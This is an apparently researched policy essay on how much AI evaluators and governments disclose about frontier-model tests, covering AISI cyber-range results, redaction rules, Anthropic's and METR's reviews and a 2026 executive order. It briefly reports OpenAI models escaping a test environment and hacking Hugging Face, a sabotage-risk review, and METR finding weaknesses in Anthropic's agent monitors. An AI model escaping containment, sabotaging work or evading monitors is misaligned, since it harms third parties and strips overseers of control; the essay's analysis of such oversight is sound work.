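The US government's testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing reports on what models can do, so the best recent example comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no weak route deliberately left for the models to find.

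The announcement gave the subject, a verdict and a good deal of detail about the size of the result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) based the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* on the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run by the same model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI published the medians as well as the record, so a careful reader could see that five hours was not typical.

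A model that succeeds in all twelve of its test runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, it would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Readers can work this out if they know the number of runs, but not if they read only that "the model passed."

The test conditions matter more than the statistics for interpreting the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range had automatic defences but no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The range was also smaller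 than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less network to navigate. AISI nonetheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model may be capable of more than one test can reveal.

The public learned much less about the attacks. Accounts of AISI's technical report describe in general terms how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, but do not reproduce those tools, the models' commands or the transcripts of the runs. The setup error is among the most specific details AISI explained, and explaining it carried little risk because the faulty network belonged to a fictional company.

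This information could help readers partly judge whether the risk is acceptable. Almost any criminal could afford the $168 cost, but criminals can't simply buy the model with its safeguards off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI did not measure uplift, or how much the models could help a human attacker. That figure would matter most to anyone worried about misuse.

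Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences, which puts much of the cost of managing the risk on network owners. People who think OpenAI should pay instead have all the facts they need to argue for that.

The report came too late to help the public judge whether release should wait. AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and AISI published two weeks after that. OpenAI rated the model as Critical at launch, added stricter safeguards, and vetted customers who wanted broader access for security work. But until December the public had only OpenAI's own assessment. If a test could affect a release, at least a short public version of the results should come out before the release.

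A second evaluation shows why readers need the test conditions as well as the verdict. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI had tested the same model on what it called a hardened network, and the model broke in on every run it finished. A reader with only the two verdicts would have to choose between them, but the conditions suggest how both could be true, since AISI's models started with a foothold and faced no active defenders. Irregular also broke its results down by skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent at evading detection, where the earlier model had scored 51 percent. Those figures suggest that it is still useful to have a security team watching the network.

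### What outside assessors should publish

AISI tests models from outside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how independent evaluators could work inside a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access. They would see far more secrets than an outside tester, so Charnock and colleagues consider how much the evaluators should tell everyone else, and distinguish four levels of disclosure.

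One option is for the evaluators to publish nothing, not even that they visited. This keeps unrepaired weaknesses and trade secrets hidden, protects reputations, and might persuade reluctant companies to let evaluators in. But the company then faces no public pressure to fix what the evaluators find.

Reviewers could publish a statement that names the company and gives the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a statement can create a false sense of security, because readers may take the review itself as a sign that all is well.

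A summary report adds the main findings and recommendations, what the evaluators could see, and how uncertain they are. It is easier to check for sensitive material than a longer report. But readers can't examine the evidence, and the evaluators and the company may disagree about what belongs in the report. The company might want to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it exposed a serious weakness.

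A detailed report also gives the methods, evidence and reasoning, so readers can separate the solid conclusions from the tentative ones, and other companies can learn from it. But it also means more material to check, a greater risk of exposing something dangerous, and probably fewer companies willing to take part. If the company removes a lot of the evidence, the extra length may not help readers much.

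Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company would get a limited time to point out errors and request redactions on narrow grounds, while the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted. Reporting this often seems justified, since AISI spent five months building a range that it expected to last, and the models beat it at the first attempt.

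The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had happened. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also reduce the most damaging reports to a statement that a review had happened. If such clauses became common, readers would be right to take that statement as a sign of damaging findings.

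The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that companies could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to somebody else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unflattering. In practice, limits on redaction have been looser. When evaluators investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, their agreement let the company redact any non-public information except a description of the review's scope and terms.

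### What the law lets companies remove

Three sets of rules address what developers may cut from the safety documents they must publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

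| | What a company may remove | Must it explain the removal? | Who holds the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | What it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Yes. It must describe the kind of material and the reason, as far as the reason itself allows | The company, for five years |
| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
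| EU Code | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The Code sets no such duty | The EU's AI Office receives it, with exceptions for national security law |

California and the EU have each solved half of the problem. Readers in California learn that something has been removed and roughly why, but no official automatically sees the full text. Unless a whistleblower comes forward, nobody outside the company may ever check the stated reason against the removed text. In the EU, an official body can read everything, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. European readers may not notice that anything has been removed. A better rule would require companies to explain what they remove and to show the full text to an outside reader. Neither requirement seems to make the other harder to meet.

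California law lets companies redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety, so requiring them to describe each redaction helps only if they say which reason applies.

### Safeguards and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security measures are harder to describe safely than test results. Cryptographers settled their version of this problem long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret.

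Kerckhoffs's principle rests on the observations that designs leak, because many people build, sell and steal the machines that use them, and that secrecy hides a design's mistakes from friends as well as enemies. The Mifare Classic, a chip used in many transport and entry cards, relied on a secret cipher until researchers worked it out and found it weak. In 2008 the chip's maker asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing the details. The court refused, holding that the harm came from selling a flawed chip rather than from the article.

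A cipher can remain secure after its design is published because only the key has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for an attacker to search even with full knowledge of the design. An AI system's filter against dangerous requests has no equivalent of a key. It is a trained model whose errors even its makers can't list, and anyone with a copy could privately try millions of phrasings until one got through. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators with access to safety filters could learn about weaknesses and workarounds that would help an attacker if leaked. Changing a key takes moments, but retraining a filter takes much longer, and the same workaround may still succeed afterwards.

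The principle carries over only in part. It fits the protection of a model's weights quite well, since that is ordinary computer security with passwords and encryption keys. It fits filters less well, but a company can still say what kinds of defence it uses, how long skilled testers took to break them and what happened when they did, while keeping the filter itself private. It should also be able to say how much protection would remain after a leak. If very little would remain, the public ought to be told, although the reasons should stay within the company.

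Kerckhoffs's second observation applies fully to AI companies. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of them "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic's systems worked. Obscurity had hidden those weaknesses from Anthropic as well as from attackers. The company fixed one of them within a day of hearing about it.

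### Delayed disclosure of software flaws

For software flaws, a publication deadline can largely replace redaction. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maintainer in private and sets a date for publishing the details. This gives the maintainer time to write a fix and a reason not to ignore the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix and usually another 30 for users to install it. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would fall. This lets customers ask about the flaw without giving attackers much that would help them exploit it.

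Anthropic's 135-day limit works similarly, with 90 days for the fix and 45 more before the details come out. Meanwhile, its public ledger gives the number of reports and fixes. By those counts, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix on 2 November. Nobody can break into a system with these numbers, but they are enough for citizens to debate whether AI companies should report flaws faster than maintainers, many of them volunteers, can repair them, and whether the companies should pay for the repairs.

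The backlog also makes the deadline hard to keep. By 2 November the 135 days had run out for every flaw that Anthropic had reported on or before 20 June. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers exploit it. Delaying publication would take the pressure off maintainers and make outsiders wait longer to check what Anthropic said in April. One sensible compromise is to extend the deadline only where a maintainer is working on the problem, and to publish the number of extensions so that readers can see whether they have become routine.

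Some flaws have no quick fix. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in early December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography in use today. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They also did not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer or what it would cost, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public. *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

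This disclosure was from the second step of the ladder, with some reassurance and advice added. A bank can learn from it which way to move, because both companies plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. But the bank can't learn how much to spend on moving quickly. Even a rough estimate of the cost of an attack would help with that, though a hostile government could use the same estimate to judge whether the attack was worth trying. The case for withholding the size is much stronger here than it was for AISI's range, since nobody can replace the world's cryptography in 90 days.

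### When harmless facts add up

The cryptography announcement also illustrates an objection to the whole approach, which is that individually harmless facts can be dangerous in combination. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic effect. In 2018 people noticed that a public map the fitness company Strava had compiled from its users' exercise routes traced the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, although no single soldier's run had revealed anything.

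OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the names of the affected algorithms. But BagheeraAltered's newsletter could compare their statement with the date when Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of key, and with an internet company's decision to make its own switch two years earlier than planned. From these, a reader can make a reasonable guess about at least one of the weaknesses. The guess may be wrong, because Google could have had other reasons for its decision. Still, defenders can't replace an algorithm in secret, so their precautions will always leave some clues. Georgy Flerov had even less evidence when he inferred that there was an American bomb project because papers had stopped appearing.

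Officials can use the mosaic effect to justify withholding anything. Any fact might become dangerous when combined with others, and an outsider can never prove otherwise without seeing those other facts. An official who relies on this argument should therefore have to apply the uplift test to the combination, showing a reviewer which other facts it includes, where an attacker would get them, and what the attacker could do with the result.

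By that test, publishing the middle of the ladder looks fairly safe. Success rates, costs and test conditions combine into a better estimate of the danger, but not into a set of instructions. Descriptions of method could combine into instructions. Three testers could each publish a different part of how they got a model to perform at its best, and each could honestly judge its own part harmless. Language models make the parts easier to collect. Catching this would require someone to read all the reports together, and at present AISI, METR, Irregular and the developers each publish separately. A shared reviewer could do it, but a reviewer with the power to forbid publication could abuse it in the same way as the official who treats every detail as part of a mosaic. In most cases, it would be enough for the reviewer to have the power to advise and delay, with written reasons.

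### When the withholder writes the summary

A summary that leaves out dangerous details can still mislead, because the organisation that decides what to omit usually also writes the summary. Without printing a false sentence, it can report its best test result and omit its worst, or redact information that is merely embarrassing. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can be enforced only after someone notices that a statement is misleading.

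One remedy is for outsiders to publish a second account. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one the same day. The outside account quoted what the models had written as they worked, while OpenAI's quoted almost none of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also states at the start that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. However, the investigators spent only six days on site, could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

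Another remedy is to let an outsider read the unredacted text and say publicly whether the cuts were fair. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, and both the report and the review were revised several times. METR did it again in March 2026 for the report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the redactions on four points: what kind of material was cut, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest in knowing, and whether the cuts mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

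Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed with the reason given for three of the first four, but judged that the other was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. For the fifth, it thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. It judged that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. These corrections are small, but a reader of the public version could not have made any of them. They are also evidence that Anthropic had not used the redactions to hide bad news.

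However, a reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss information that was never in the report, and Anthropic's most interesting omissions were of this kind. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its assessment. It learned, for instance, that an automatic check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4 percent of them, and that one experiment had faults in its method, so the model had probably performed worse than the report said. METR published both facts in its review, but said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing it had shared privately.

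Reviewers can also make redactions easier to judge by listing the kinds of material removed. Sato, a METR employee, did this after the group's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The removed material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and Sato said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. This disclosure is useful, but extracts of reasoning are evidence, and readers who might have drawn other conclusions from them could not see them.

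This all depends on the reviewer's independence, and METR has been frank about the limits of its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove any of their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment.

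A law that made such reviews compulsory would reduce the companies' power over their reviewers. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, but it could not avoid having one. No law required METR's pilot, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

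## Keeping the rules public when the evidence is secret

Outside reviewers can check a company's redactions only if someone gives them access to the redacted material. A government that tests AI models in secret may give no outsiders access, but it can still tell citizens that it runs the tests, which law allows them, and what standard a model has to meet. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Dennis Thompson argued that secrecy is legitimate only with this kind of openness.

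### Thompson's dilemma and his remedy

Thompson starts from a conflict within democracy. Some policies that voters want would fail if officials carried them out in the open, yet voters can't hold officials to account for actions they don't know about. For example, the dates of surprise restaurant inspections have to stay secret, because a restaurant that knew the date would clean its kitchen for that day. But if the whole programme were secret, nobody could find out whether inspectors ever visited a restaurant owned by the mayor's brother.

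Thompson considers two partial solutions. Officials can keep a secret for a while and answer for it afterwards, or they can debate a type of policy in general terms and hide only the particulars. Answering afterwards comes too late if the harm is irreversible, and a general debate may be too abstract to cover the details that turn out to matter. Thompson therefore argues that officials may hide the content of a policy only if they have defended the decision to hide it in a process that the public can see. He calls this second-order publicity, meaning openness about the fact of secrecy, its rules and its reasons. It is not enough for an official to conclude privately that reasonable citizens would agree, since real citizens might have raised an objection that the official missed.

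The town with the restaurants could meet it quite easily. Its council could debate surprise visits in an open meeting, publish the hygiene code, name the department that inspects, and post each restaurant's grade on the door. It would keep only the dates secret, until the inspector arrived.

The damage a secret does also depends on whether outsiders know it exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow when members of the public know that officials are withholding a particular piece of information, and deep when a small group of officials also conceals that it is withholding anything. An employee can ask what happened in her boss's closed meeting about her performance only if she knows the meeting took place. Most state secrets fall in between, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they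 find out. He finds substantial arguments for keeping secrets in general but thinks deep ones are much harder to justify.

One objection is that the existence of a secret can be sensitive. Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because papers on fission had stopped appearing. If an official notice had said that fission research was now secret, he could have drawn the same conclusion without searching the journals. In such a case, officials could tell a committee of the legislature instead of the public, which makes the secret shallower without announcing it to an enemy. The objection has little force when the government has already announced the programme.

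A bigger worry is that a government can too easily claim second-order publicity. It could announce that it withholds "certain security matters" under "applicable law" and say it has met Thompson's requirement. The rules have to be specific enough for an outsider to notice when an official breaks them.

### A checklist of five items

Five items cover most of what outsiders need to know about a secret review of a dangerous technology. A government can publish or withhold each one separately.

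- **That the review exists.** Nobody can question a review they have never heard of.
- **Its legal basis.** Legislators need this to amend or repeal the power, and a court needs it to decide whether officials have exceeded it.
- **Its criteria.** Citizens can dispute a standard they can read, and companies can try to meet it.
- **Who decides.** With names or at least offices, outsiders can look for conflicts of interest and missing expertise.
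- **The outcome.** If a model passed, people can later compare that verdict with what the model did.

None of the items can replace another. Suppose citizens learn that officials cleared one company's model in a week and held up a rival's for a month. Without the criteria, citizens can't tell whether the second model was more dangerous or its maker was less popular with officials.

The items also differ in how much they could help an attacker. The criteria might include test questions that reveal a weakness, and a detailed outcome might show which attacks work. But learning which statute an agency relied on is unlikely to help a terrorist.

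### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. The process would include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations given early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

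The order does reasonably well on the first items of the checklist. It discloses that the review exists and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting several named officials. The criteria are mostly secret. The benchmarks and threshold are classified, but the order does disclose that the tests concern cyberattacks. This is useful because it shows readers that the order sets up no equivalent tests for biological weapons. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not commit them to telling the public anything about outcomes.

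The order's legal basis is thin. It relies on the President's general authority under the Constitution and the law, and the online law journal Just Security points out that the order invokes no existing statutory authority. A purely voluntary scheme may not need much legal authority, and the order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence or a requirement for permission before release.

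The scheme soon became harder to call voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Everyone in the world lost access to them as a result. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit described below, says the bureau relied on an export-control power that no one had ever used to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the directive itself concerned access by foreign nationals, and that another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

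Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Even so, if companies take part because they fear another 90-minute directive, the scheme needs the same clear legal basis as a compulsory one.

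### The testing centre stops publishing

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, gave Americans some of this evidence by testing leading models and publishing reports on them. In September 2025 and May 2026, it published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about the reported order to stop publishing. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published, he supported the administration's work on cyber defence and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", keep publishing. His reasons had more to do with industry than with democracy.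 He wrote that public findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid models with serious security flaws.

The halt most obviously affects the outcome item, but it also makes the secrecy deeper in Pozen's sense. Readers of a redacted report know which model the testing body tested and roughly what is missing. If the body publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested a particular model, so they don't know to ask for the evaluation.

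The centre changed further in the autumn. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is a problem for the "who decides" item because the organisation chart still shows an independent division of the Commerce Department, while the person with the real influence may work elsewhere.

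The UK AI Security Institute's December report gave useful figures without including the attack tools, which makes a general ban on publication hard to defend. Americans have to rely on a British report for an official account of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a company network.

### The framework that officials would not release

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told the news site Axios that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

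Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to reporters. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but it does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or the danger. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

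If those accounts are right, they contain plenty for citizens to debate but very little that an attacker could use. Citizens could ask, for example, why the scheme exempts models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The government may have a good reason, perhaps that a voluntary review can't do much about a model once it is public, but it has not had to give that reason.

Pozen's four measures show how unevenly this secret is spread. Quite a few people know the contents, including the companies the framework is meant to govern. Those who don't include rival companies that weren't invited to the briefings. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The document's existence was public within days,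 which makes it a shallow secret, the kind that outsiders can challenge. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

### The lawsuit and the 30 records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already filed requests with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records. On 7 August it asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and government agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. One agency replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None produced a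 record, and the group sued on 1 September.

The lawsuit closely fits Thompson's distinction. Protect Democracy wants the rules of the process. It states that it doesn't want classified information, and it expressly excludes the benchmarks and thresholds. The group doesn't object to testing, and Allen (2026) writes on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models should face rigorous tests for safety and security.

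The group also argued that delay would make the documents useless, and its examples show how the secrecy was hindering legislators and outside evaluators. Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to extend the legal protections for companies that share security information. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, but Congress had not seen the terms on which companies took part. California legislators faced votes on AI standards without knowing what the federal framework required. Outside evaluators were studying how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July, and couldn't find out whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure. New models were appearing every few weeks or months, so officials could apply the rules several times before a court reviewed the rules.

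The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Its letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

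| Withheld records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 protects advice within government, including legal advice and communications with the President.

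Some of these grounds are more convincing than others. The exemption for business information plausibly covers a list of a company's customers. The use of the national security exemption is harder to explain, because it applies only to properly classified material and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which US rules allow even after someone has requested a document, or the official may have been imprecise. The 2015 law was written mainly to protect information that companies share about cyber threats, so it is not obvious why it would cover a government document explaining to companies how a review works. The protection for internal advice normally fits drafts better than finished rules, although the part concerning the President can cover final documents. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court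 ruling on any of these questions.

The public still learned several things from the index. Officials were naming trusted partners to the labs by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so at least some decisions came before the final rules. The only record the government offered on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was a draft written nine days before the President signed the order. The index lists nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Nobody outside knew before October that the 28 messages existed, so they couldn't have asked about them. In Pozen's terms, the lawsuit turned some deep secrets into shallow ones, though it had not yet obtained any pages.

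### The arguments for and against secret rules

The order doesn't say why the benchmarks are classified, but there are reasonable grounds for it. A published threshold would be easy to game. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes seven of ten test attacks. A developer that knew the ten could train its model to fail four of them, and the model would escape review while remaining just as good at every other kind of attack. The test attacks could also reveal weaknesses in real systems, particularly if the NSA built them from undisclosed flaws it has found. And a foreign government that knew the threshold would learn how capable a model must be before an American agency considers it worrying.

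These arguments apply to the criteria, and to any account of the outcome detailed enough to show which attacks worked. They justify hiding less of the criteria than the government has hidden. An examination board can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the questions secret. The NSA could similarly describe what a covered model is able to do, as OpenAI does in defining a "Critical" cyber capability, and keep the test attacks secret. People could then debate whether the threshold is in the right place. A developer might still train a model to stay below the published threshold, but if the model really can't do the dangerous things described, its pass is legitimate.

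Security is a separate and fair reason to withhold the names of trusted partners until a model is on general release. Each partner has early access to the model, which may be very good at breaking into computers, and thieves could use a list of partners to decide where to try to steal it. This doesn't justify withholding the number of partners, the kinds of organisation or the rules for choosing them.

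The gaming and weakness arguments do not apply to the existence of the review, its legal basis or which office decides, because knowing these facts does not help anyone game the review.

Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress offers two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In the other, the President holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but if something like it did, the public record would look the same as it does now.

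The Brennan Center, a legal institute that criticises the administration, gives some reasons for taking the worry seriously. An earlier draft of the order allowed a 90-day review, but the President shelved it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. Some AI developers had made large donations to the President or his projects. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, when the department named it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that decision an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute influenced the June directive, but outsiders cannot check this without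 published criteria.

Publishing the rules would largely answer this charge of favouritism, because a company can't show that officials bent a rule it has never read. People detect favouritism by finding outcomes that don't match the criteria, so they need to see both, along with the names of the people who decided. If the legal basis were also published, an excluded company would know where to complain.

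The other criticism, which Mingyan Liu made of the NSA director's role, is that secret testers can make mistakes that nobody catches. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, which is a reason to expect mistakes. It is also unclear what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or if they disagree with the developer about how to fix a problem.

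Second-order publicity guards against error much less well than it guards against favouritism. Publishing who the testers are would let outsiders see whether they have the right expertise, and a published verdict might eventually prove obviously wrong. But a faulty test inside a classified programme produces a verdict that looks like any other. METR's private questions to Anthropic turned up faults that public information about the rules would not have revealed. To catch such mistakes, somebody independent has to see the evidence.

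### Public criteria and secret decisions in pathogen research

American officials faced the same problem in biology much earlier, and at first handled it rather better. After the dispute over the H5N1 papers, a series of accidents in federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived concern about research that makes viruses more dangerous. That October, the government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals, and said it would use the pause to develop a policy.

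The consultation that followed was unusually open for such a sensitive subject. The government's biosecurity board discussed the question in public meetings, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The government published a long assessment of the risks and benefits by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and an ethicist wrote a separate analysis. The board published its recommendations in May 2016. The participants did all this without publishing instructions for making a pandemic virus, because they were arguing about which experiments are worth the risk and who should decide.

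The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and published a framework for reviewing future proposals. A funding agency would refer any proposal that it reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A group of experts in the department would then assess it against eight public criteria. Among other things, the work had to be scientifically sound, its benefits had to justify its risks, and no safer method could work equally well.

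The department then applied these public rules in private. In February 2019 *Science* reported that the review group had approved two projects the previous year without any announcement. They belonged to the laboratories of Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had written the disputed H5N1 papers. The department did not name the reviewers, and it said it couldn't publish their reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of the competition for grants.

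Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, objected to the secrecy in The Washington Post that month. An accident could start a pandemic, so people everywhere were bearing the risk, but they couldn't see how the government had weighed it or judge how rigorous the review had been. Inglesby and Lipsitch also doubted that anyone should do these experiments at all, but their objection to the secrecy would hold even if the experiments were justified.

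Public criteria were not enough because the most important one, that "the benefits justify the risks," called for a judgment. Reviewers could honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same proposal, as the biosecurity board had done over Fouchier's paper. A reader who knows only the criterion and the verdict learns almost nothing about the reviewers' reasoning.

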